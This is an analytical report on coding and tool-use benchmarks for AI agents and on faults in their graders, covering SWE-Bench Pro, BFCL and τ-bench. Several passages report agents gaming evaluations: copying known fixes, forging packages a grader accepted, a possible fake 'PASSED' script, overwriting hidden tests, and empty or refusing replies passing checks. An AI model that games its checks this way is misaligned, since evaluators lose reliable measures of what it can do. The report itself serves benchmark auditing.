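Scale AI released a repaired version of the public set in October 2026. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe repairing 391 tasks and discarding 89, which left 642. They changed or removed 66% of the tasks, more than twice the share OpenAI estimated was broken. The two figures count different things, because 223 of the repaired tasks had changes only to the files that run the grading.

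Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. If a hidden test checked something the instructions had left out, they added it to the instructions and left the test unchanged. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, then had to solve the task from the revised instructions. If the tests themselves were faulty, the team usually discarded the task.

The team also found that agents had cheated. In earlier checks, one leading model had copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those solutions held up once the team blocked GitHub. With the network closed, some agents forged software packages they could not download. The old grader ran in the same container as the agent, so it accepted these forgeries. It would also have passed an agent that fixed nothing and replaced Python with a script that printed "PASSED".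 The new version copies the agent's patch into a clean container and grades it there.

On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solves 99.4% of the tasks, all but four. Dan and colleagues accept that small differences between the best systems "are not capability differences". At least some of the tasks that systems failed on the old version were faulty. The repaired version still separates weaker systems, especially on a subset of 51 hard tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. But the solutions to the tasks are still public, so a model can pass a task by remembering its solution from training.

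### Newer coding benchmarks

Three newer benchmarks try to avoid these faults by changing who writes the tasks or how the grader works. In their latest results, Claude Opus 5.5 has a small lead over GPT-6 Astra on each of them:

| Benchmark | What the score counts | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior SWE-Bench | Correct solutions | 61.8% | 60% | Snorkel AI |
| Senior SWE-Bench | Correct solutions that also meet quality standards | 39.3% | 36.8% | Snorkel AI |
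| FrontierCode 2.0 | Weighted criteria, zero if an essential one fails | 45.5% | 42.8% | Cognition |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Weighted criteria, with partial credit | 67.3% | 63.7% | Vrdoljak and colleagues |

**Senior SWE-Bench** gives agents short requests like those an engineer might send to a colleague. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* shows a 549-character request to find out why a database log keeps growing, beside a SWE-Bench Pro task of 5,888 characters. A short request leaves the agent free to choose its own function names and structure, so fixed tests would reject many good solutions. For tasks that add a feature, a second agent therefore reads each submitted solution and writes tests to fit it, following instructions from a human expert.

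Snorkel AI checks this second agent by running it three times on the reference solution, which must pass every time, and three times on the unchanged code. This would catch a badly broken grader, but not one that accepts wrong solutions that look plausible, which is a bigger danger when the grader adapts its tests to the code it is testing.

GPT-5.5's score of about 16% with design counted comes from Snorkel AI's original leaderboard. The current leaderboard gives it 29.5% with the same harness and effort setting. The tasks or the grading have presumably changed, so scores from the two leaderboards are not comparable.

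**FrontierCode** addresses another weakness of SWE-bench, which is that code can pass the tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the automated grader and would not have merged many of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assumed that maintainers would also reject every patch that had failed the grader. OpenAI's audit, published two weeks earlier, makes that doubtful, so METR may have underestimated how many patches are good enough to merge.

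In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked maintainers of 36 projects to write tasks and define what they would merge. Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours. A solution scores zero if it fails any of the criteria designated as "blockers". When a correct solution uses different names from the reference, a language model adapts the tests to it. Any tests the agent writes must fail on the original code, which shows that they can detect the problem.

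In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same, but the lines would end up in different places if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker, so the solution scored zero. An ordinary test would have missed the flaw, but another maintainer might have accepted it.

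Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors on FrontierCode than on SWE-Bench Pro. The tasks are private, so outsiders cannot check this figure, and Cognition sells its own coding agent. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that a later version also scores runs as zero if they looked up solutions online.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks from more projects. Six models that had scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1 now score between 23.9% and 45.5%. One of them, SWE-2, fell from third place to last, so even a carefully built benchmark can rank models differently when its tasks change.

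**ExpertCrowd-SWE** tests its graders before it tests any models. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, had engineers from the freelance network Toptal write 100 changes to real projects and keep their solutions unpublished. Every grader must give the reference solution full marks, and must give zero both to the untouched code and to a patch that only adds a comment. Nearly half of the tasks also come with control patches that the grader has to classify correctly:

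- 35 tasks have a different but valid solution, which must pass.
- 30 tasks have a patch that cheats, for example by editing the tests, and must fail.
- 42 tasks have a lazy patch, which must score low.

A valid alternative solution with a different function name would have exposed the fault in the pylint task. But 65 of the 100 tasks have no valid alternative solution, so their graders could still be too narrow. To limit contamination, Vrdoljak and colleagues released only 24 tasks and kept the other 76 private.

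They also measured how much the choice of tasks affects the scores. Repeating the runs on the same tasks would move a model's score by at most 1.9 points either way, while a different sample of similar tasks could move it by 3.3 to 5.5 points. Claude Opus 5.5's lead of 3.6 points over GPT-6 Astra is not statistically significant. The lead also depends on how the testers treated unfinished runs. They excluded and repeated 27 of Claude Opus 5.5's runs that hit a limit on steps or output, and none of GPT-6 Astra's. If those runs had counted as zeros, Claude Opus 5.5 would have lost roughly 3.6 points, its whole lead.

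### Ganhotra's audit trail

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published leaderboard should include an audit trail. The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests depend on, what the developers did to prevent leaks and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard should also show a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

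OpenAI's audits fall short of this standard because the company published its conclusions without saying which tasks were faulty. If it listed the 82 faulty tasks in Verified, anyone with a model's task-by-task results could recalculate its score on the other 418. That would mostly remove the ceiling that faulty tasks put on scores, but not the effect of memorised fixes.

AI companies already acknowledge some of these problems in footnotes. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI put an asterisk on its SWE-Bench Pro score when it announced GPT-5.5, to warn of memorisation, and that Anthropic added a similar note for Claude Opus 4.7. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark, Expert-SWE, without describing its tasks or how they were checked. Ganhotra wants companies to publish an audit trail for internal benchmarks too.

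A full audit trail is harder to combine with held-out tasks, because a list of the details that hidden tests depend on is close to an answer key. Developers could instead publish overall error rates and keep the tasks private. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan a similar approach, in which an independent judge checks their graders on a sample of runs and they report how often the two disagree.

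## The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard and tools written for tests

SWE-bench takes its tasks and graders from the archives of real software projects. Researchers who wanted to test tool calling had no such archive, so many of them wrote tools and requests for their tests. The best known of these tests is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from the Gorilla research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It measures whether a model can turn a request into a correct tool call. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the de facto standard for measuring this. In most of its tasks no tool ever runs, which keeps the test cheap and repeatable but leaves out much of what happens when an agent uses a real MCP server.

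### API-Bank, ToolBench and StableToolBench

Two tests from 2023 came before BFCL. API-Bank mainly checks whether a model fills in individual calls correctly. ToolBench uses more than 16,000 real web APIs, the interfaces through which programs use online services. Web APIs change, fail and disappear, so the same model could score differently from one month to the next. In 2024, StableToolBench made scores steadier by simulating the APIs, but a simulated API can return answers that the real one never would.

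### How BFCL grades a call

Patil and colleagues say there was no standard test before theirs because it is hard to decide when a call is valid and hard to collect varied functions from real life. Running every call would take thousands of working services, many of them private. BFCL's main method avoids running the calls by comparing each one with an answer key. A program parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, which breaks it down into the function's name and the names, types and values of its arguments. The key can list several acceptable values for an argument, such as both "Illinois" and "IL".

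Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, ran BFCL's checker on its own tasks and on four other datasets, and looked at the calls it rejected. One of them used a tool called `search_books`. The model wrote

`search_books(keywords=["haunted house", "mystery"], genre="mystery")`

while the answer key had the keywords in the order "mystery", "haunted house". The function name is right, the arguments are present and the keywords are a list of text strings, as they should be. But the checker compares lists item by item, finds "haunted house" where it expects "mystery", and fails the call. A book search would normally return the same books either way.

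Another rejected call requested a ranking of players with `limit=50`. The key also contained `page=0`, which the tool's description gave as the default. The two calls therefore do the same thing, but the checker ignores defaults and reported a missing argument.

Such mistakes lower scores only slightly on BFCL's own single-turn tasks. Agarwal and colleagues graded GPT-5.3-chat's answers to 2,351 of these tasks, and the model scored 84.1% with BFCL's checker and 86.7% with a more tolerant one of their own. Their checker accepted 67 answers that BFCL's had rejected, and rejected six that BFCL's had accepted. Some of the 67 may be real errors, because the tolerant checker also accepts phrases that a small language model rates as similar enough.

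BFCL's checker is unreliable on other datasets. On xLAM-60K, a set of 60,000 function-calling examples from Salesforce, it gave the same model 17.4%, while the tolerant checker gave 82.3%. One cause is that BFCL's checker stops with an error when an argument has the type "object", JSON Schema's name for a nested record, whereas BFCL's own tasks use "dict". MCP servers describe their tools in JSON Schema, so anyone who wanted to grade MCP calls this way would have to fix the checker first.

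*Notation Matters* (2026) rates BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses because structural grading needs no model judge. But *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) points out that functions that just return their arguments test only whether a model can write a call, and the results may not carry over to tasks where one call depends on the result of another.

BFCL also had a set of tasks that ran the functions. In an example from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a user asks for the odds of rolling exactly five sixes in 20 throws of a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, and the grader compares its result with the result of the model's call. Comparing results avoids disputes over the order of a list or an omitted default, but requires working code for every function. Version 4's task categories no longer include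 this set.

### What versions 2 to 4 added

Version 1 tested single requests. The model might have to fill in one call, pick one function from several, or make several calls at once. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) notes that the calls in these tasks never depend on each other's results. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* lists what came next:

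- **Version 2** (August 2024) added "live" data contributed by companies and open-source developers. Salesforce AI Research, which has worked with the Berkeley team, puts the contributions at thousands of APIs and prompts.
- **Version 3** (September 2024) added conversations of several turns, in which the model has to use the results of earlier calls.
- **Version 4** (July 2025) added web search, memory and a test of how sensitive models are to changes in format.

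Agarwal and colleagues describe a version 3 task that shows why several turns are harder. A user first asks the agent to add Omega Industries to a watchlist, which requires looking up the stock's symbol. Later the user asks to buy 150 shares at the current market price. The agent must call `get_stock_info`, read the price of $457.23 and put it in the order. If it skips that step and guesses $557.23, it produces a well-formed order with the wrong price.

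For these conversations, BFCL runs the calls in simulated services, such as a virtual file system, and checks the state they leave behind. According to *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), a task passes only if both the state and the model's responses match the reference on every turn. This is a strict form of end-state grading, since one early mismatch fails the whole task.

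Some tasks test whether the model avoids calling a tool when none fits the request. In one, the user asks for the area of a triangle, and the only available tool calculates body mass index. The grader passes any model that makes no call, so a model that fails to respond at all can also pass.

EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of a third-party testing tool, counts 5,106 tasks in version 4. All but 16 of them contribute to the overall score, with these weights:

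| Kind of task | Tasks | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, original data | 1,150 | 10% |
| Single-turn, contributed data | 1,351 | 10% |
| No suitable tool on offer | 1,124 | 10% |
| Several turns | 800 | 30% |
| Web search and memory | 665 | 40% |

BFCL is known for comparing parsed calls, but that method now accounts for only a fifth of the overall score. Web search and memory account for two fifths, with 13% of the tasks and probably only 255 different questions. Prompt-length statistics are identical across the two web search sets of 100 tasks each, and across the three memory sets of 155 each, which suggests that each group repeats the same questions under different conditions. The new weights also make overall scores on version 4 incomparable with those on version 3.

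Web search brings back the problem that StableToolBench tried to solve, because the queries go to a commercial search service. EvalScope warns that the test results may be all zeros if the tester's account runs out of credit. Search results also change over time.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *MCP-AgentBench* that BFCL's rankings may not match people's experience, because users found Claude 3.7 Sonnet better than GPT-4o at complex work with tools, while BFCL might rank them differently. On their own test, which uses real MCP servers and a model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 53.0% of tasks and GPT-4o passed 30.7%. They did not measure how well either ranking predicts what users prefer, so their argument is a reason to check BFCL but not evidence that it is wrong.

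### An audit of four graders

The 67 answers that Agarwal and colleagues reclassified as correct show how often BFCL's comparison is too strict, but not how often its answer keys are wrong, because both checkers used the same keys. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, looked for both faults by having people review complete runs. They covered BFCL, two benchmarks built on real MCP servers, and τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with simulated customers. Three experts read the request, the calls, the results and the final answer for each of 496 attempts, and decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted. The review took 89 hours, or just under 11 minutes per attempt.

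The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases, or 18.5%:

| Benchmark | How it grades | Attempts reviewed | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Database state and checks on the reply | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Parsed calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

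Fixed rules did not reliably beat model judges. The official grader failed 25 of 50 BFCL conversations, 20 of them because the actual state did not match the expected state. In some of those 20, the agent had left out a step, but in others the state differed from the reference only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request.

The 20% for BFCL is much higher than the roughly 3% of single-turn answers that Agarwal and colleagues found wrongly rejected. Both figures could be right if most of the problems are in the multi-turn conversations or the answer keys. Vaghasiya and colleagues do not break the 40 disagreements down by type of task, or say how many made the agent look better than it was.

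They do report the direction of the grading errors for τ²-bench, where eight verdicts were too harsh and three too lenient. In one of the harsh ones, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent adds $402 and $306 and answers $708. The grader fails the agent because it searches the reply for "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. In one of the lenient ones, a customer wants to return two orders, and the agent passes the request to a human without calling the return tool. The agent passes the test because the expected final state of the database is the same as the initial one.

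Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a spread of 18.9 percentage points. That spread tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation of 5.4 points is a better measure of the noise. With that much noise, two single runs of the same system would differ by more than seven points about a third of the time. The standard deviation over 95 tasks would be 4.7 points if each task had an independent 69.4% chance of passing, equal to the average score in these runs.

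Some of this variation comes from the agent rather than the judge, because the agent did the tasks again each time. To separate the two, a tester would have to grade one fixed set of runs repeatedly. The software that Vaghasiya and colleagues used may also cause some of the instability. It has a model write new grading criteria for each task on every run, and it uses GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, although LiveMCPBench's own paper recommends a stronger one.

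The audit is good evidence that these graders make mistakes, but its percentages are less certain. Vaghasiya and colleagues do not explain how they chose which attempts to review, and if they favoured suspicious ones, the true rates are lower. They reviewed only one model per benchmark, and another model could trigger different faults. They also propose a rival benchmark, Tool-Veritas, whose verdicts matched experts' verdicts in 401 of 420 cases. Those cases come from different tasks and models, so the comparison does not show that its grader would do better on the audited tasks.

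### A random draw from the MCP Registry

Better graders would not make a benchmark's tools more like the ones people use. Afsar examined that problem, starting with the tools on real MCP servers. Researchers studying MCP usually choose popular servers, pick working ones by hand or repair broken ones, so their studies cannot show what a typical registry entry is like. Guo and colleagues, for example, began with 369 candidate servers, and three people spent seven days selecting the 33 that ran reliably, handled only text and kept no information between requests.

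Afsar's census of the official registry on 22 August 2026 found 24,135 servers. From these he took the 7,258 active ones that run on the user's own machine and come from npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages. He drew 400 at random and tried to start each one once, without passwords, repairs or second attempts:

| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the opening handshake | 195 | 48.8% |
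| Failed the handshake | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

Servers that simply failed outnumbered those with missing passwords by nearly three to one, although missing passwords are the usual explanation for why researchers cannot test a public server. Afsar tried each server only once, so some of the failures may have been temporary, and he treats 48.8% as a lower bound on the share that could ever start. A server that supported only the July 2026 version of MCP, which has no handshake, would presumably have failed too, but few developers had probably dropped the older versions within a month.

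Of 24 hand-picked servers, 16 (66.7%) completed the handshake. Afsar attributes the 17.9-point difference from the random draw to choosing servers by hand. With only 24 servers, though, the true rate for hand-picked ones could plausibly be from about 47% to 82%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The random draw also gives unpopular servers the same chance of selection as popular ones, so it describes what is in the catalogue. Most users probably come across far fewer broken servers.

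The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools. The median server had eight, and the largest had 300. None of the tools had a fatal error in its schema, so a benchmark that gave servers points for valid schemas would hardly separate them. Safety annotations varied much more. These optional labels show an agent, before it calls a tool, whether the tool can destroy data or only read it. No annotations were present on 58.8% of the tools, compared with 41.5% in the hand-picked set. Labels covered every tool on 72 servers and were missing entirely from 122. Afsar counted the labels but did not check whether they were accurate.

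For a benchmark designer, the missing labels matter more than the broken servers. A test can reasonably leave out a server that does not start, since no agent could use it. But a test that includes only well-labelled servers removes a difficulty that agents face in real use, where they often have to guess from a tool's name and description whether a call will delete something.

### Are BFCL's tools like real ones?

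Afsar then compared the 2,766 real tools with those in BFCL v4 and in UltraTool, another collection written for testing. He first removed exact repeats, meaning tools with the same name and description. These made up 68.8% of the entries in BFCL and 85.6% in UltraTool, but only 0.4% of the real tools. The benchmark figures are high mostly because a designer can use one tool in many tasks. Counting the raw entries therefore greatly overestimates how many different tools a benchmark has.

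To find near-duplicates among the remaining tools, Afsar turned each name and description into a list of numbers, one for every word or pair of words, with more weight on rare ones. The similarity of two tools with lists a and b is then

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a as a vector. The result is 0 for two tools with no words in common and 1 for two with the same words in the same proportions. Afsar counted a tool as a near-duplicate if at least one other tool in the collection reached 0.70.

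| Collection | Distinct tools | Near-duplicates | Near-duplicates across servers or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real MCP servers | 2,756 | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| BFCL v4 | 2,724 | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| UltraTool | 2,032 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Near-duplicates among real tools are always in the same server, where a developer might write `list_x`, `get_x` and `create_x` with almost the same description. Nearly all of BFCL's near-duplicates have a counterpart in a separate task. Tasks with almost identical tools probably test much the same thing, so BFCL's thousands of tasks are less varied than their number suggests. Raising the threshold to 0.90 leaves 2.7% of BFCL's tools as near-duplicates and none in the other two collections.

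Invented tools need not be repetitive. UltraTool is as synthetic as BFCL but has fewer near-duplicates than the real servers. Repetition is therefore a fault of BFCL in particular, and its designers could fix it by removing or rewriting the repeated tools. Synthetic tasks may still be a weak basis for comparing agents for other reasons.

These figures have several limits. The sample leaves out servers that run remotely, and about half of the registry's servers are available only in that form. Servers of the kind Afsar tested fell from 35.1% to 30.7% of the registry in the 39 days before the sample was drawn. His BFCL figures also leave out the tools for conversations and memory, which are in separate files. A BFCL task averages 1.8 distinct tools, while a real server averages 14.2, so leaving out matches within the same task or server was bound to change BFCL's figure less. That difference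 in tool counts cannot explain why the figure for real tools fell to zero.

Other researchers have found widespread copying of code between MCP projects, which seems to contradict a figure of zero. Afsar checked whether copies were missing from his sample because they had failed to start, and found no sign of this. He could not rule out that developers copy code and then rewrite the descriptions.

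His method would miss such copies because it compares words, not what the tools do. His result is therefore compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that almost every MCP tool has a functional alternative, because real tools often do the same job under different descriptions. An agent connected to several servers has to choose between such tools, and a benchmark with no near-duplicates could still never test that choice.

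## τ-bench and simulated workplaces

Most of BFCL's single-turn tasks end once the model has written a function call. τ-bench, released in June 2024, tests whether an agent can resolve a customer's request correctly while following a company's rules. The company, its customers and its records are all invented, so the test is cheap, harmless and easy to repeat, but the system that does best in it may not do best in a real workplace.

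### How a τ-bench task works

Yao and colleagues built two simulated workplaces, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The airline's database contains 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that read the database and six that change it. It also receives a written policy, with rules such as how many gift cards a customer may combine in one payment. A second language model plays the customer. It follows instructions that the agent cannot see, so the agent has to ask for the information it needs.

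In one airline task, the customer wants to travel a day later on the same flight numbers. The agent has to find the reservation, check that the policy allows the change, and call `update_reservation_flights` with flights HAT227 and HAT139, the new date and the right gift card. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the correct calls would have left, so an agent that moves the flights to the wrong day fails even if its messages were helpful. In some tasks, the program also searches the agent's messages for required text, such as a total.

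This form of end-state grading lets the agent look things up in any order. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared runs with the reference solutions. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing call that changes data cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. Much of that gap follows from the grading method, because a wrong change leaves errors in the final database, while a needless lookup doesn't alter it.

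In the first tests, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was only about 25%. Some of the inconsistency may come from mistakes by the simulated customer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a 40% error rate for the simulated shopper, including 12% with critical errors.

### Passing by doing nothing

Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. But an agent that returns an empty reply also leaves it unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50), more than GPT-4o did, and 6% of the shop tasks (7 of 115).

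An agent that printed all the data in its reply passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, because the required text in a few tasks was as short as "4".

The fault distorts pass^k even more than pass@1. An agent that does nothing behaves the same way every time, so its airline score stays at 38% no matter how many attempts must succeed, while a working agent's score falls as that number rises.

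Working agents probably gained much less than 38 points from the fault, since a competent agent would pass most of these tasks without it. Weak and overcautious agents benefited more, because an agent that refuses every request gets the same credit on these tasks as one that reads the policy and checks the ticket.

These tasks are worth keeping, because real customer-service agents do have to refuse some requests. A better grader would check that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it could not give a refund. The graders in τ²-bench, the 2025 successor, can do this by requiring particular tool calls or by checking a written condition such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue".

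τ²-bench avoids the problem in its new telecom tasks. Barres and colleagues had a program confirm that each task stayed unsolved until the program had applied every step of the solution. The older tasks did not get this check. The same fault affected the τ²-bench run that Vaghasiya and colleagues saw pass even though the agent returned neither of the customer's orders. In *τ³-Bench* (2026), Sierra, which builds customer-service agents and maintains the benchmark, announced tighter grading for the older tasks, but did not say in the announcement whether an idle agent could still pass any of them.

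### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues found the fault while applying their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published in July 2025. Its two core conditions are that an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and that the grader passes an attempt only if it solves the task. The checklist also covers reporting, including whether developers disclose known faults and statistical uncertainty.

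They applied it to ten popular benchmarks with public code. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Some of the faults were severe:

- **SWE-Lancer**, a test of paid programming work, kept its hidden tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. An agent could overwrite the tests without knowing the password and score 100% without doing any of the work.
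- **KernelBench** tests code for graphics processors. Its checks varied the numbers in the input data but never the shape or memory layout, which overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.
- **OSWorld**, a test of using a desktop computer, relied on live websites. Changes to those sites broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

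Nine of the ten benchmarks had no published score for a trivial agent. Running such an agent takes almost no effort and would have revealed the τ-bench fault immediately.

Zhu and colleagues chose benchmarks for their popularity, so the counts don't show how common such faults are in general. The checklist can also miss faults when it relies on developers' own descriptions. τ-bench received full marks for verifying its answer keys because its paper described manual checks, but many of the keys later turned out to be wrong.

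### Wrong answer keys

Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every τ-bench task by hand. In one airline task, a passenger whose flight is delayed does not want to change or cancel the booking. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed.

Under another key, a booking with no checked bags passed but the same booking with three free bags failed, although the policy allowed both. Three keys were empty even though the customers needed a cancellation, a change of flights or a new booking, so an agent that made no changes to the database would have matched all three.

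Cuadron and colleagues found that the customers' instructions also lacked necessary detail in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. In one case, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one. They estimate that errors in the benchmark capped scores at about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop.

After they corrected the airline tasks, the order of the three models they tested changed:

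| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place on the original tasks to first on the corrected ones. Each score is an average of three runs on 50 tasks, so the six-point spread on the original tasks could easily be chance. The 20-point gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3 on the corrected tasks is much less likely to be. The original benchmark therefore did not show a large difference between these two models.

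Princeton University's agent leaderboard dealt with the problem by leaving out the faulty tasks. Its page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns of known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks. The best accuracy is 58.8% on that page and 83.1% on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers only the remaining 26 tasks. Sierra instead repaired the tasks in its March 2026 τ³-bench release, adopting many corrections from Amazon's audit and several from Anthropic.

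### Successors and scores in 2026

In τ-bench, only the agent can act on the database. The telecom tasks in τ²-bench also give the customer tools, because a support agent often has to talk someone through a repair. If a customer's mobile data isn't working, the agent can check the account and turn on roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the simulated phone. The phone's state also helps keep the simulated customer accurate. Barres and colleagues report that the simulated customer has an error rate of 16% in the telecom tasks, compared with 40% in the retail tasks.

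Each telecom task combines small parts. Each part has a function that creates a problem, one or more tool calls that fix it, and a check that the phone works again. Combining parts from 15 groups produced 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. In mid-2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of the telecom tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 34%.

These scores have since risen sharply. According to Sierra, leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, shop and telecom tasks on a single attempt. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* page lists the benchmark as saturated.

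The newer banking tasks are harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) puts a bank's rules in about 700 linked documents, which the agent has to search during the conversation. Some tools appear only in those documents. To handle a disputed payment, an agent may need to find the right policy, then block the card, file the dispute and credit the customer provisionally, in the right order. Grading is still based on the database, and *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that 96 of the 97 tasks need no model judge.

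In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the banking tasks at pass^1 and 9.3% at pass^4. Even when Sierra gave models the documents they needed, the best score was about 40%, so finding the right documents is not the only difficulty. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% at pass^1 and 20.6% at pass^4, according to ZenML, which keeps a database of case studies on deployed language models.

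Another extension, τ-Voice, turns 278 of the shop, airline and telecom tasks into phone calls with accents, background noise and interruptions. ZenML (2026) reports that the best voice agents completed 30% of tasks in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026. A voice agent can fail by mishearing one letter of a confirmation code, so the same database check tests hearing as well as tool use.

AppWorld, released in 2024, uses the same idea without the simulated customer. The agent receives one complete instruction and carries it out in simulated everyday apps. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) describes AppWorld as having nine apps with 457 functions, and tasks that require combining information from several apps while ignoring irrelevant data. The grader checks that the agent reached the goal and changed nothing it should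 have left alone. With no simulated customer, AppWorld has one less source of random variation, but it does not test whether an agent can ask a good question or refuse an improper request.

### The case against synthetic workloads

τ-bench and AppWorld are synthetic workloads, meaning that their developers invented the tools, data or tasks instead of taking them from real use. The argument against using such tests to compare systems needs more than proof that real work is different. If real work is harder for every system by about the same amount, scores will fall but the ranking will stay the same. The differences have to affect some systems more than others. There is decent evidence that synthetic and real workloads differ, but very little that the differences change rankings.

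**Tidy tool descriptions.** A designer who writes all the tools for a test can make their names and descriptions clear and consistent. Real tools are messier in at least some ways, and most of those in Afsar's sample lacked safety labels. For *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that many open-source servers had bugs or lacked functions that their tasks needed. They repaired the servers before testing any agents, so a benchmark built on real software can be tidier than the software itself. But the schemas in Afsar's sample had no fatal errors, and BFCL is repetitive, which is a different fault from being too neat.

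**Missing faults and delays.** τ-bench's database always answers. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that real services require access keys, limit how often a program can call them and change their interfaces. These problems may not change rankings much. Princeton's leaderboard rates agents' robustness to faults on the 26 clean airline tasks, presumably by making tools fail on purpose. Twelve of the 13 agents score between 0.95 and 1.00, and the other scores 0.81. If these faults resemble real ones, they would mostly hurt one weak agent. The leaderboard also shows that testers can add faults to a simulated workplace. The claim that slow responses would change rankings is still conjecture.

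**Artificial starting data.** The telecom database in τ²-bench has four customers and nine phone lines, so an agent has few chances to pick the wrong record. Li and colleagues argue that nearly the same request is easier in a folder with one useful file than in one with ten mixed files. That is very plausible, but their comparison of benchmarks shows that benchmarks with invented data can avoid the problem. Tasks in GAIA2, which uses invented data, took an average of 22.5 rounds of tool calls, compared with 7.5 in MCP-Universe, which uses real servers.

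Language models tend to write easy tasks unless pushed to write harder ones. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed two collections of training examples that models had written. More than 75% of the tools only read information, and in more than 90% of the examples the tool calls depended little or not at all on one another. A model classified the data, and human experts agreed with it on nearly all of a sample of 200.

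Shi, Zhao and colleagues found the same bias in ToolBench's training data, which uses real web APIs, because easily accessible APIs mostly retrieve information. Choosing tools for convenience can therefore make a workload shallow, whether or not the tools are real. The more carefully designed τ-bench has 13 tools that change data and 12 that read it. Separately, a model may have an advantage on tasks it wrote itself.

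The code that generates τ²-bench's telecom tasks is public, so a developer could train a model on the 2,171 tasks that are not in the test. The model could learn the 15 groups of phone problems without getting much better at other support work, while a company's real customers would keep bringing new problems. The claim that leading developers have done this is conjecture.

Other generated data does raise scores. Shi, Zhao and colleagues trained base models on simulated conversations and improved their results on BFCL and τ²-bench. In some cases the models matched or beat the original developer's instruction-tuned versions. The gains may reflect real skill, since the training tasks came from a different generator.

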